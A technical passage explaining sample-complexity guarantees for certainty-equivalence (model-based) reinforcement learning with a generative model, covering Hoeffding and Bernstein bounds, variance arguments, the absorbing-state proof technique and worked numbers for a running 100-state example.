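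Applying the inequality to sets of states works much better. Half the L1 distance is the largest amount by which the model overestimates the probability of any set of states. For a set chosen in advance, the estimated probability is the fraction of samples that land in it, an average of zeros and ones, so it is too high by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). There are 2^S − 2 sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the set of all states. A union bound over these sets and all pairs shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every L1 distance is at most

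√(2(S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ))/n).

Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, attribute the bound for a single distribution to a 2003 technical report by Tsachy Weissman and co-authors. They also point out that the largest value of (P̂ − P)V, over all functions V with values between 0 and D, is D/2 times the L1 distance between P̂ and P. Bounding the L1 distance is therefore equivalent to bounding the error in the estimated average of every such V at once.

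The table shows how many samples per pair each of the two bounds requires for an error of at most a tenth of the range of V, with 4 actions and δ = 0.05.

| States | One fixed V | Every V at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 485 | 3,916 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 35,222 |
| 10,000 | 715 | 347,254 |

With 10,000 states, 715 samples per state-action pair leave most of the estimated probabilities at zero, but they are enough to estimate the average of one fixed V. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that one can reliably estimate a policy's value from far fewer samples than it takes to learn the transition probabilities.

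The difference comes from whether errors can cancel. Suppose that an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent draws 100 samples. If V is 10 in fifty states chosen beforehand and 0 in the others, the true average is 5. The estimate is within 1 of it about 96% of the time, because the sample overrepresents some of the valuable states and underrepresents others. If V is instead chosen after seeing the sample, with 10 for each state that appears in it and 0 for each that doesn't, the estimated average is 10. But the sample contains only about 63 of the 100 states, so the true average is about 6.3. The errors add up because this V is 10 in every state whose probability the sample overestimates and 0 in every state whose probability it underestimates.

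No better proof can remove the dependence on S, because when the S next states are equally likely and n is large, the average L1 distance is about 0.8√(S/n). For 100 states, reducing this average to 0.2 takes about 1,600 samples, so the figure of 3,916 is too high by a factor of at most 2.5. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives a sharper L1 bound for large numbers of outcomes. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which limits the L1 distance, and shows that for equally likely outcomes this divergence becomes small only if the samples far outnumber the outcomes.

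The random variation around this average does not grow with S. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) uses McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that a single sample can change only slightly. Replacing one sample changes the L1 distance by at most 2/n, so with probability at least 1−δ the distance exceeds its mean by no more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). A 2017 paper by Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia gave this last expression, which does not depend on S, as a bound on the whole L1 distance. Qian and colleagues show why that bound fails. For 100 equally likely states and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.4/√n, while the average distance is about 8/√n and the actual distance is rarely far from that average.

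### Functions that depend on the data

Hoeffding's inequality can also cover several functions without covering all of them. Chen and colleagues state it for any finite list of functions that is independent of the samples. A list of K functions adds only ln K to the logarithm, which is about 7 for a thousand functions. But the running example has 4^100 deterministic policies, and listing all their value functions adds 139, twice the 69 that the 2^100 sets of states add. Covering every policy this way therefore takes more samples than learning the whole distribution.

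The learned policy's value function depends on the samples, a problem the next section addresses. Jamieson avoids this problem in fixed-length tasks by using separate samples for each step. A value function learned from the samples for later steps is then independent of the samples for the current step, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as if it were fixed. This argument doesn't work in the discounted problem, because the agent uses the same samples for every step. Hoeffding's paper also covers some sums of dependent variables, and *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* bases its analysis on that variant.

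### When the data decide the sample count

An agent with a generative model can fix n in advance, but one that learns while acting often can't, because its results influence what it tries next. Suppose the owner of the machine keeps repairing it until a repair succeeds, then estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. The true rate is 0.2, but the average estimate is 0.40, because the owner always stops right after a success.

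Hoeffding's inequality can be false if the final count is treated as fixed. For 60 attempts planned in advance, it limits the probability of an error above 0.175 to 5%. But whenever the owner needs 60 attempts to get one success, the estimate is 1/60 and the error is 0.183.

The usual fix is another union bound, this time over the possible counts. We can treat the outcomes of all future attempts as a list written in advance, with the agent deciding only how far to read. If the average of the first n outcomes is accurate for every n up to some maximum N, it is accurate wherever the agent stops. Requiring accuracy for all N counts replaces ln(2SA/δ) with ln(2SAN/δ). In the running example, with N = 10,000, the count that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in every mean reward rises from 485 to 945. If there is no maximum, the agent can allow a failure probability of δ/(n(n+1)) for each count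 n, because these add up to δ.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces independence with the weaker condition that each new term has mean zero given everything observed so far. For any fixed V, the difference between V at the sampled next state and its expected value meets this condition, even if the agent chose the action in response to earlier outcomes. Chen and colleagues include the inequality for data that an agent collects step by step.

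### Why rewards cost less than transitions

If rewards are deterministic, one sample of each state-action pair is enough to learn them exactly. Estimating random rewards takes more samples, but still far fewer than estimating transitions, because a reward has a range of 1 and the value of the next state has a range of 1/(1−γ). The required number of samples grows with the square of the range.

Suppose the agent wants to know the value of one fixed policy in the running example to within 0.5. If only the rewards are unknown, each mean reward can be off by 0.05, and 1,937 samples per pair are enough. If only the transitions are unknown, the error in predicting the policy's value at the next state must be at most 0.5/9, or 0.056, and the bound requires 156,822 samples per pair. The ratio of the second sample count to the first is γ²/(1−γ)², which is 81 for γ = 0.9 and 9,801 for γ = 0.99.

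When the rewards and transition probabilities are both unknown, the agent can estimate them from the same samples. Each draw gives a reward and a next state, and the sum r + γV(s′) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this sum bounds both errors together. In the running example, the sum has a range of 10, compared with 9 for γV(s′) alone, so unknown rewards increase the number of samples required per pair by 23%, to 193,607. With γ = 0.99, the increase would be only 2%.

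## The first complete guarantees

The agent picks the learned policy π̂ for its high value in the estimated model, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to that value. A complete guarantee has to account for this.

### Why the chosen policy looks too good

Suppose the owner of the machine can choose among twenty repair methods. Each restores a worn machine with probability 0.2, but the owner doesn't know this and tries each method ten times. For a method chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of five or more successes at 17%, and the exact probability is 3.3%. But the owner will choose the method with the most successes, and that method has five or more 49% of the time. Its estimated success rate averages 0.45. At that rate, repairing is worth 8.02 in the estimated model, but its true value is 6.43.

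The inequality still holds for each of the twenty methods, but not for whichever did best, because the samples determine which method that is. The union bound corrects for this. If the best method has five or more successes, at least one of the twenty does, and the probability of that is at most 20 × 3.3%, or 66%. More trials soon offset the factor of 20. After fifty trials of each method, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of an estimate of 0.5 or more is at most 0.00012 for each method, and therefore at most 0.0025 for the best one.

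An agent that solves an estimated model makes the same kind of choice, but among 4^100 deterministic policies in the running example. The problem affects only one of the three brackets that add up to the value gap:

V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The first bracket concerns π⋆, which is a property of the environment, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The second is never positive. The third is the amount by which the model overestimates the value of the policy that is optimal in the model, and that policy depends on the data. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, call this dependence the key challenge.

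One remedy is to test π̂ on fresh samples. Because π̂ doesn't depend on these samples, they give a reliable estimate of its value. In the running example, suppose the agent chooses π̂ using about 168,000 samples per pair and tests it on a separate set of the same size. Then, with probability at least 0.95, the gap is at most 1 plus the amount by which the first estimate of π̂'s value exceeds the second. If the two estimates agree, the agent can conclude that its policy is good. But nothing guarantees in advance that they will agree, so this test doesn't provide a sample complexity bound, which must guarantee a small gap before any samples are drawn.

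The three guarantees below are of this kind, and each handles the third bracket differently. The transition guarantee relies on the estimated model being accurate enough for every policy at once. The policy guarantee takes a union bound over all deterministic policies. The V⋆ guarantee uses only the optimal value function, not that of π̂. All three assume the rewards are known.

### The transition guarantee

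If the model is accurate for every policy, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The simulation lemma limits the value gap to γε_T/(1−γ)², and Hoeffding's inequality limits the transition error ε_T to √(2(S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ))/n) with probability at least 1−δ. Combining the two gives the first complete guarantee:

value gap ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) × √((S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ))/(2n)).

The right-hand side is at most ε as soon as

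n ≥ 2γ²(S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ)) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

In the running example, S ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(SA/δ) is 8.99, which add up to 78.3. The factor 2γ²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) is 16,200. The agent therefore needs about 1.27 million samples per pair, or 507 million in total, to learn a model with 40,000 transition probabilities.

Such a model gives the value of every policy to within 0.5, so the agent can trust the estimated value of π̂. The L1 distance doesn't involve rewards, so the guarantee still holds if someone changes the reward function after seeing the data, as long as rewards stay between 0 and 1. An engineer could collect the samples once and use them for many tasks in the same environment. The other two guarantees don't allow this because they rely on value functions for one particular reward function.

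Small choices in the proof considerably change the number of samples needed. According to the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes II*, 2γ²(ln(2SA/δ) + S)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair are enough to estimate every policy's value to within ε. Ensuring a gap of at most 1 this way requires ε = 0.5, and therefore 7.1 million samples per pair. Most of the difference comes from the proof of the simulation lemma, which halves the error bound by first subtracting the midpoint of the value range. This divides the number of samples by four. Bounding each transition probability separately, as Zhang does, would require 579 million samples per pair in the running example.

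### The policy guarantee

The transition guarantee covers every conceivable value function, although π̂ can only have one of a finite number. Each of the A^S deterministic policies has a true value function that doesn't depend on the samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of these functions. *Sample complexity in finite MDPs*, another set of lecture notes, uses this fact as follows:

1. By the exact formula for the error, the first bracket is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error |(P − P̂)V^π⋆|. The third bracket is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest |(P − P̂)V^π̂|.
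2. For one fixed function V with values between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the one-step error is at most (1/(1−γ))√(ln(2SA/δ)/(2n)) for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1−δ.
3. A union bound over all A^S value functions replaces ln(2SA/δ) with ln(2SA/δ) + S ln A.
4. The estimated model always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the agent chooses one, V^π̂ is among the functions that the union bound covers, whatever the samples were.

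Adding the two brackets gives

value gap ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) × √((ln(2SA/δ) + S ln A)/(2n)).

In the running example, ln(2SA/δ) is 9.68 and S ln A is 138.6, which add up to 148.3. The agent therefore needs 16,200 × 148.3, or about 2.40 million, samples per pair.

With more than two actions, this guarantee is worse than the transition guarantee, because there are more policies than sets of next states. The formulas differ only in the terms under the square root, where S ln A replaces S ln 2. With two actions, they are almost the same.

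Counting policies is better when the agent has few to choose from. If an engineer limits the choice to 1,000 policies in advance, S ln A becomes ln 1,000, which is 6.9, and the requirement falls to about 269,000 samples per pair. The gap is then measured from the best of those 1,000 policies. Planning with a shorter horizon can also reduce the number of candidates, as a later section explains.

Both guarantees also bound the first bracket more loosely than necessary. Because π⋆ is fixed, its one-step error needs no union bound over policies or sets. Bounding the first and third brackets separately, each with half of the failure probability, reduces the policy guarantee's requirement from 2.40 million samples per pair to about 964,000, and the transition guarantee's from 1.27 million to 594,000. The requirements still grow at the same rate with the number of states and the horizon.

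### Applying Hoeffding's inequality to whole returns

The policy guarantee applies Hoeffding's inequality to single steps and adds up the errors over the horizon. Kearns, Mansour and Ng's earlier trajectory tree method compares policies by their returns over entire simulated futures. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) shows that certainty equivalence implicitly makes the same comparison.

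They cut off the horizon after H steps and pick one of the n samples for every combination of state, action and time step. These picks define a deterministic environment, which they call a world, where each policy earns a single return between 0 and 1/(1−γ). A policy's H-step value in the estimated model is exactly the average of its returns over all possible worlds. These returns are not independent, because many worlds share samples. But the worlds can be sorted into batches in which no two worlds share a sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for dependent sums applies to the overall average.

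Some worlds use the same sample at two different time steps. An agent that revisits a state in such a world always sees the same outcome, which biases the return. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues require enough samples to make such worlds a small fraction of the total, rather than correcting the bias.

A whole return has a range of only 1/(1−γ), and no later step of the proof multiplies its error by another factor of the horizon, but each world uses H samples of every pair. The required number of samples therefore grows as the cube of the effective horizon, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the fourth power. In the running example, H is 37, and the union bound over policies requires about 17 million samples per pair. The condition that keeps biased worlds rare raises this to 43 million.

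The whole-return bound has an advantage at long horizons when δ is extremely small, because the ln(1/δ) term then outweighs all the others. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the coefficient of ln(1/δ) in the sample requirement is 118,400 for the whole-return bound and 16,200 for the transition guarantee. The two coefficients are about equal at γ = 0.99, and the whole-return bound has the smaller one at longer horizons.

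### The V⋆ guarantee

It is also possible to bound the gap without ever estimating the value of π̂. An earlier section derived the inequality

value gap ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)²) × max |(P − P̂)V⋆|,

in which the only value function is V⋆. The learned policy does appear in the proof, but only in the weights used to add up the one-step errors. These weights depend on the samples, but they always sum to 1/(1−γ), so the proof needs no information about which policy the agent chose. Since V⋆ is a single fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the state-action pairs are enough:

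value gap ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)³) × √(ln(2SA/δ)/(2n)).

The number of states now appears only inside the logarithm, but the bound has an additional factor of the effective horizon. In the running example, the agent needs 1,620,000 × 9.68 samples per pair, or about 15.7 million, twelve times as many as the transition guarantee requires.

The additional factor comes from acting greedily on estimated values. By the same argument, estimating Q⋆ to within 1 for every state-action pair takes only 39,206 samples per pair. But a greedy policy can lose up to 2/(1−γ) times the estimation error, a factor of 20 here. To ensure a gap of at most 1, the agent has to estimate Q⋆ to within 0.05, which takes 400 times as many samples.

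Agarwal and colleagues derive the same formula in their textbook and call the estimate of Q⋆ behind it crude. They credit Kakade's 2003 work with a similar rate. Singh and Yee's greedy bound is tight for arbitrary errors in the estimated values, but here the errors all come from one estimated model, and the agent follows that model's optimal policy. In a 2020 paper, Agarwal and colleagues use this structure to show that the loss of a horizon factor is avoidable.

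The V⋆ guarantee matters more for theory than is apparent from its numbers. It shows that fewer than S samples of each state-action pair can be enough if S is large enough, even though each pair has S transition probabilities. With the other numbers of the running example unchanged, the n required for a gap of at most 1 falls below S at about 36 million states.

### The effect of the number of states

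The table gives the number of samples per pair that each guarantee requires for γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and four actions, along with the power of the effective horizon in that requirement. This power is twice the one in the bound on the gap because the error falls only as 1/√n.

| Guarantee | Functions or sets covered | Power of 1/(1−γ) in n | 100 states | 1,000 states | 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
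| Transition | 2^S sets of next states | 4 | 1.27 million | 11.4 million | 113 million |
| Policy | A^S value functions | 4 | 2.40 million | 22.7 million | 225 million |
| V⋆ | one value function | 6 | 15.7 million | 19.4 million | 23.1 million |

Each time the number of states grows tenfold, the transition and policy guarantees require nearly ten times as many samples per pair. The number of pairs also grows tenfold, so the total number of samples grows almost a hundredfold. The V⋆ guarantee requires less than a quarter more samples per pair.

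The V⋆ guarantee needs fewer samples than the transition guarantee when S ln 2 + ln(SA/δ) exceeds ln(2SA/δ)/(1−γ)², or roughly when the number of states exceeds 1.44 ln(2SA/δ) times the square of the effective horizon. The comparison does not depend on the tolerance ε. With four actions and δ = 0.05, the two guarantees need the same number of samples at about 1,800 states if γ is 0.9, and at about 253,000 states if γ is 0.99. The transition guarantee is therefore better for small environments with long horizons, and the V⋆ guarantee for large environments with short horizons. The policy guarantee never needs the fewest samples unless the choice of policies is restricted.

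A smaller requirement here means only that the proof is more efficient. The agent follows the same procedure in all three cases, and its true value gap doesn't depend on the proof. Since all three guarantees are valid, the smallest number is always sufficient.

### The effect of a longer horizon

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the effective horizon from 10 to 100. The effect on the sample requirement depends on whether ε stays fixed or grows with the maximum value. A gap of 1 is a tenth of the maximum value when γ is 0.9 but a hundredth when γ is 0.99, so keeping the tolerance at a tenth requires raising ε to 10. The table shows the samples needed per pair in both cases for the running example.

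| Guarantee | γ = 0.9, ε = 1 | γ = 0.99, ε = 1 | γ = 0.99, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 1.27 million | 15.3 billion | 153 million |
| Policy | 2.40 million | 29.1 billion | 291 million |
| V⋆ | 15.7 million | 19.0 trillion | 190 billion |

With ε fixed at 1, the requirements of the transition and policy guarantees grow by a factor of 12,100, the product of 10,000 from the fourth power of the horizon and 1.21 from γ². The requirement of the V⋆ guarantee grows by a factor of 1.21 million because it depends on the sixth power of the horizon.

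If ε is always a tenth of the maximum value, it grows in proportion to the horizon and cancels two powers of the horizon. The transition and policy guarantees then require 121 times as many samples, and the V⋆ guarantee 12,100 times as many. This comparison is usually fairer because a gap of 1 with γ = 0.9 and a gap of 10 with γ = 0.99 both correspond to losing 0.1 of reward at every step. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend relative accuracy in their textbook because values grow with the horizon.

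The growth is still steep when the target is relative, with two horizon factors remaining in the transition guarantee and four in the V⋆ guarantee. The 2020 paper by Agarwal and colleagues lists bounds for several methods of finding a near-optimal policy with a generative model. With ε fixed, the power of the effective horizon in these bounds ranges from seven, for a 1999 method by Kearns and Singh that learns action values without building a model, down to three. The third power comes from taking the variance of the values into account, which the next section covers.

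### Solving the estimated model approximately

All three guarantees assume that the agent finds the exact optimal policy of the estimated model. In practice, it may stop early with a policy whose value in that model is up to ε_opt below the best. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* treat this planning error as a separate term in the decomposition of the gap. When the agent stops early, the second bracket, which compares π⋆ with the learned policy in the estimated model, may be as large as ε_opt instead of at most zero. The transition guarantee still limits the other two brackets because it holds for every policy. The gap therefore grows by at most ε_opt, with no factor of the horizon. The same is true of the policy guarantee if the learned policy is deterministic.

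To keep the total gap at 1, the agent has to reduce the statistical error to 1 − ε_opt, which multiplies the number of samples by 1/(1 − ε_opt)². Alternatively, it can make ε_opt smaller with more computation. If the agent runs value iteration starting with all action values at zero, then after k sweeps the values are within 10 × 0.9^k of the optimal ones for the estimated model. By Singh and Yee's bound, the greedy policy is then within 200 × 0.9^k of the best policy for that model. The table shows the trade-off for the transition guarantee.

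| Planning error ε_opt | Sweeps of value iteration | Samples per pair for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 | 5.07 million |
| 0.1 | 73 | 1.57 million |
| 0.01 | 94 | 1.29 million |

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues remark that solving the estimated model only to within ε/2 would change their sample bound by at most a constant factor. In the transition guarantee that constant is four, so the agent needs almost 3.8 million more samples per pair if it stops at 57 sweeps instead of 94. The 37 sweeps it saves take very little computation by comparison. One sweep multiplies each of the 40,000 estimated probabilities by a value, so all 94 sweeps take about 3.8 million multiplications, while just counting the samples takes more than 500 million steps.

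An agent can also remove the planning error completely by using policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's exact value and improving the policy greedily. This reaches an exact optimum after finitely many rounds. Each round requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, which is easy for 100 states but takes a lot of computation when there are very many.

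For the V⋆ guarantee, planning error adds to the error in the estimated action values, and the greedy step multiplies both by 2/(1−γ). After k sweeps of value iteration, planning error again adds at most 200 × 0.9^k to the gap, so 94 sweeps keep its contribution below 0.01. The main theorem of Agarwal and colleagues (2020) covers any planning method whose policy has action values within ε_opt of the best in the estimated model. Their bound adds 9ε_opt/(1−γ) to the gap, which is 90ε_opt in the running example. Keeping this term below 0.01 requires an ε_opt of about 0.0001, which value iteration reaches after 137 sweeps instead of 94.

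## Using variance to remove a factor of the horizon

The guarantees so far use only the range of a value function, and their sample requirements grow with the fourth or sixth power of the effective horizon. Using the variance instead lowers the power to three, so SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in total are enough, up to constants and logarithms. The next section explains why no method can improve on this rate. Proving that certainty equivalence achieves it at every tolerance, without unnecessary logarithms, took from 2012 to 2026.

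### Bernstein's inequality

Let X₁, …, X_n be independent random numbers between a and b, with mean μ and variance σ². With probability at least 1−δ,

|average − μ| ≤ √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + (b−a) ln(2/δ)/(3n).

The range b−a appears only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n and soon becomes much smaller than the first. A variable with range b−a has a variance of at most (b−a)²/4, and at that maximum the first term equals Hoeffding's bound. Bernstein's inequality is therefore slightly worse than Hoeffding's in the worst case and much better when the variance is small. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. To estimate its mean reward to within 0.01 at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 samples and Bernstein's requires 961.

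The agent doesn't have to know the variance, because Bernstein's inequality appears only in the proof. For a value function V, the proof uses the one-step variance σ²(s, a), which is the variance of V at the next state after the agent takes action a in state s. In the running example, V lies between 0 and 10, so the one-step variance can be as large as 25. If it were 25 for every state-action pair, Bernstein's inequality would not improve the bound.

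### Why one-step variances cannot all be large

The variance of a policy's return limits how large its one-step variances can be along a trajectory. Let G be the return, the discounted sum of rewards, of an agent that starts with the pair (s, a) and then follows a fixed policy π. With deterministic rewards, G differs from its mean for two reasons. The next state s′ may be better or worse than average, which contributes γ(V^π(s′) − Σ P V^π). The return G′ from s′ onwards may also differ from its own mean, which contributes γ(G′ − V^π(s′)). Whatever s′ is, this second contribution averages to zero, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add:

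Var(G from (s, a)) = γ²σ²(s, a) + γ² × (average over s′ of Var(G from s′)).

This is the law of total variance applied to returns. It has the form of a Bellman equation, with γ²σ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor. Applying it again at each later step gives

Var(G) = γ² × E[σ²(s₀, a₀) + γ²σ²(s₁, a₁) + γ⁴σ²(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E denotes the average over trajectories. The first reward is certain and the rest of the return lies between 0 and γ/(1−γ), so Var(G) is at most γ²/(4(1−γ)²). Dividing by γ² shows that the discounted sum of one-step variances is at most 1/(4(1−γ)²).

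For γ = 0.9 this limit is 25. If every one-step variance were 25, the sum would be 25/(1 − 0.81), or about 132. A policy can therefore have a single step with the largest possible variance, but not a long series of them. Suppose a fair coin flip at the start decides whether the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step or 0 at every later step. The one-step variance is 25 at the flip and zero from then on, because a state can have value 10 only if its reward is certain to be 1 at every step.

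Randomness can also be spread over the whole horizon. For example, a device might give a reward of 1 per step and break with probability 0.1 at each step, after which it gives nothing. With γ = 0.9, the value of a working device is 5.26, its one-step variance is 2.49, and the discounted sum of variances is 9.2. With γ = 0.99 and a breaking probability of 0.01, the one-step variance is 25, ten times as large, while the largest conceivable one-step variance grows a hundredfold, from 25 to 2,500. The device's variance grows in proportion to the horizon and the largest conceivable variance in proportion to its square, and the improved guarantees remove this extra factor of the horizon.

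Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, combined Bernstein's inequality with a recursion for the variance of returns, which they took from Sobel (1982) and Munos and Moore (1999).

### From variances to a cubic bound

The error in a policy's value is exactly the sum of its one-step errors, weighted by discounted visits. Bernstein's inequality limits each one-step error to about σ(s, a)√(2L/n), where σ(s, a) is a standard deviation and L is a logarithm such as ln(2SA/δ). The remaining step is to bound the weighted sum of these standard deviations.

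1. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ). An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the weighted sum of standard deviations is at most √(1/(1−γ)) times the square root of the weighted sum of variances.
2. The weights in this sum are γ^t, whereas the law of total variance uses γ^(2t). Agarwal and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that changing from one to the other at most doubles the bound.
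3. The weighted sum of variances is therefore at most 1/(2(1−γ)²), and the weighted sum of standard deviations is at most √(1/(2(1−γ)³)).

For γ = 0.9 the result is 22.4, whereas the sum would be 50 if the standard deviation were 5 at every step. Multiplying the result by γ√(2L/n) gives an error in the policy's value of about γ√(L/((1−γ)³n)), compared with γ√(L/(2(1−γ)⁴n)) from Hoeffding's inequality. This divides the number of samples needed for a given error by half the effective horizon, or by 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99.

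This calculation leaves out two things. One is the second term of Bernstein's inequality. The other is a mismatch: the error formula counts visits in the estimated model but uses values from the true one, while the law of total variance needs both from the same model. Azar and colleagues deal with the mismatch by showing that the variances in the two models differ only by an amount that vanishes as n grows. Controlling these terms costs them large constants. Their theorem states that

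n = 68 ln(12SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough to estimate every entry of Q⋆ to within ε, for any ε below 1. In the running example, with ε just under 1, this comes to about 780,000. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality requires only 39,206 for the same accuracy, even though it grows with the fourth power of the horizon. With 100 states and 4 actions, the cubic bound becomes the smaller of the two only when the effective horizon exceeds about 163.

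The theorem also bounds the error in estimating Q⋆, not the shortfall of the learned policy. Singh and Yee showed that acting greedily on the estimates can multiply the error by 2/(1−γ), which raises the power of the horizon in the sample bound from three to five. Azar, Munos and Kappen avoided this increase in a longer 2013 paper, but only for tolerances up to √(1/((1−γ)S)). In the running example that limit is 0.32, which is below the target of 1. The restriction also means that the total number of samples must be at least of the order of S²A, the number of transition probabilities.

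### Making one state absorbing

The learned policy is harder to analyze because its estimated value depends on the same samples as the model's errors. If we exchange the roles of the two models in the exact formula, the overestimate V̂^π̂ − V^π̂ becomes a sum of one-step errors (P̂ − P)V̂⋆, weighted by how often π̂ visits each state-action pair in the true environment. The weights depend on the data through π̂, but this causes little difficulty because the law of total variance holds for every policy, including one chosen with the data. The harder part is V̂⋆, the optimal value function of the estimated model. It depends on all the samples, including those of the pair whose error we want to bound, so Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply to that error.

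Agarwal and colleagues found a way to separate the two. For a given state s and action a, they alter the estimated model in one place:

1. They make s absorbing, which means that the agent never leaves it, and set its reward to (1−γ)u. The value of s is then exactly u. All other states keep their estimated transitions.
2. The optimal value function of the altered model, V̂^(s,u), uses no samples from s. For any u fixed in advance, it is therefore independent of the samples of (s, a), and Bernstein's inequality applies.
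3. If u happens to equal V̂⋆(s), the altered model has the same optimal values as the estimated model, because the Bellman equations of all other states are unchanged.

The right u depends on the samples, so the proof has to cover a range of values. A grid of closely spaced values is enough, because u is a single number and changing it changes every other value by at most the same amount. Agarwal and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that V̂⋆(s) lies in a known interval around V⋆(s), and place 1/(1−γ)² evenly spaced points in that interval. In the running example there are 100 points, and a union bound over them adds ln 100 = 4.6 to the logarithm, compared with 69 for covering all sets of next states and 139 for covering all policies.

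With this construction they prove that certainty equivalence achieves a value gap of at most ε if

n ≥ cγ ln(cSA/((1−γ)δ))/((1−γ)³ε²),

for a constant c that they leave unspecified. The result holds for γ of at least 1/2 and for tolerances up to 1/√(1−γ). It needs no additional factor for acting greedily, because it bounds the value of π̂ directly.

### Fewer samples than the model has parameters

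The bound on n depends on the number of states only through a logarithm. The total number of samples, SA times n, therefore grows roughly in proportion to S, while the number of transition probabilities grows as S². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent has fewer samples than parameters once S exceeds 1/((1−γ)³ε²), which is 1,000 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Most of the estimated probabilities are then zero, and the estimated distribution of next states is badly wrong for many state-action pairs.

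The absorbing-state construction shows why the policy can still be good. The samples of one pair influence V̂⋆ only through the value of one state, so for that pair V̂⋆ behaves almost like a function chosen in advance. The errors in the hundred or million estimated probabilities therefore largely cancel when the agent averages V̂⋆ over those probabilities. A function fitted to the errors, like the earlier V that was 10 exactly where the sample had landed, could prevent this cancellation, but V̂⋆ can't fit them closely enough by adjusting one number.

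Variance-reduced Q-value iteration had such a guarantee before certainty equivalence did. This method updates estimates of Q⋆ and controls their variance explicitly, and in 2018 Sidford and co-authors used it to reach the cubic rate for tolerances up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that earlier results for certainty equivalence were weaker because of the analysis, not the method. Chen and colleagues report that methods which estimate a model are now known to be statistically optimal even when samples are scarcest, though they need more memory and computation, whereas standard versions of Q-learning are suboptimal in some cases.

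### Extending the guarantee to every tolerance

The limit of 1/√(1−γ) on the tolerance is 3.16 for γ = 0.9, so it allows the running example's target of 1. The limit is more restrictive relative to the maximum value when the horizon is longer. A tenth of the maximum value equals the limit at an effective horizon of 100 and exceeds it beyond that.

The limit comes from the mismatch between models. Agarwal and colleagues bound the variance of V̂⋆ by the variance of V^π̂ plus a term that contains the error they are trying to bound. The error therefore appears on both sides of the inequality, multiplied on the right by (γ/(1−γ))√(8 ln(8SA/((1−γ)δ))/n). The proof works only if this factor is below 1, so n must be at least on the order of 1/(1−γ)². In the running example, this means about 8,700 samples per pair, far fewer than the guarantee for ε = 1 would require with any realistic constant. But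 when the tolerance is loose and the horizon is long, this condition requires more samples than the accuracy target does.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the limit by changing the method slightly. Before planning, the agent breaks ties by adding a small random number to each reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and c(1−γ)ε/(SA)⁵ for some constant c. In the running example, the upper end is about 10⁻¹⁴ times c. Their proof expands the error in more detail and has to track the learned policy, whereas Agarwal and colleagues tracked only its value function. A tiny change in u can switch the optimal policy if two actions are almost equally good. The random additions make such near-ties very unlikely, so the altered model at a nearby grid point has the same optimal policy as the original.

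The exponent 5 only illustrates how small the perturbation can be. Li and colleagues note that any fixed exponent of at least 1 works, and with an exponent of 1 the upper end would be 0.00025 times c. They also analyse a variant that leaves the rewards unperturbed and, in each state, picks the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within a small random margin of the best. Both methods achieve the cubic rate for every tolerance up to 1/(1−γ), and their guarantees begin at about 1/(1−γ) samples per state-action pair, up to a logarithmic factor.

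Neither is quite the plain method, which solves the estimated model unchanged. An earlier paper by Matthew Zurek and Yudong Chen covered the plain method for every tolerance, but its data requirement includes the cube of a logarithm. In the running example that logarithm, ln(SA/((1−γ)εδ)), is 11.3, so cubing it makes the requirement 127 times larger than the uncubed logarithm would, ignoring other constants. Their November 2026 paper, *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removes both the cube and the logarithm's dependence on ε and γ. The table lists the results that reach the cubic rate for the learned policy.

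| Result | Method | Largest ε covered | In the running example | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013 | certainty equivalence | √(1/((1−γ)S)) | 0.32 | ln(SA/δ) |
| Sidford and co-authors, 2018 | variance-reduced Q-value iteration | 1 | 1 | ln(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) × ln(1/((1−γ)ε)) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | certainty equivalence | 1/√(1−γ) | 3.16 | ln(SA/((1−γ)δ)) |
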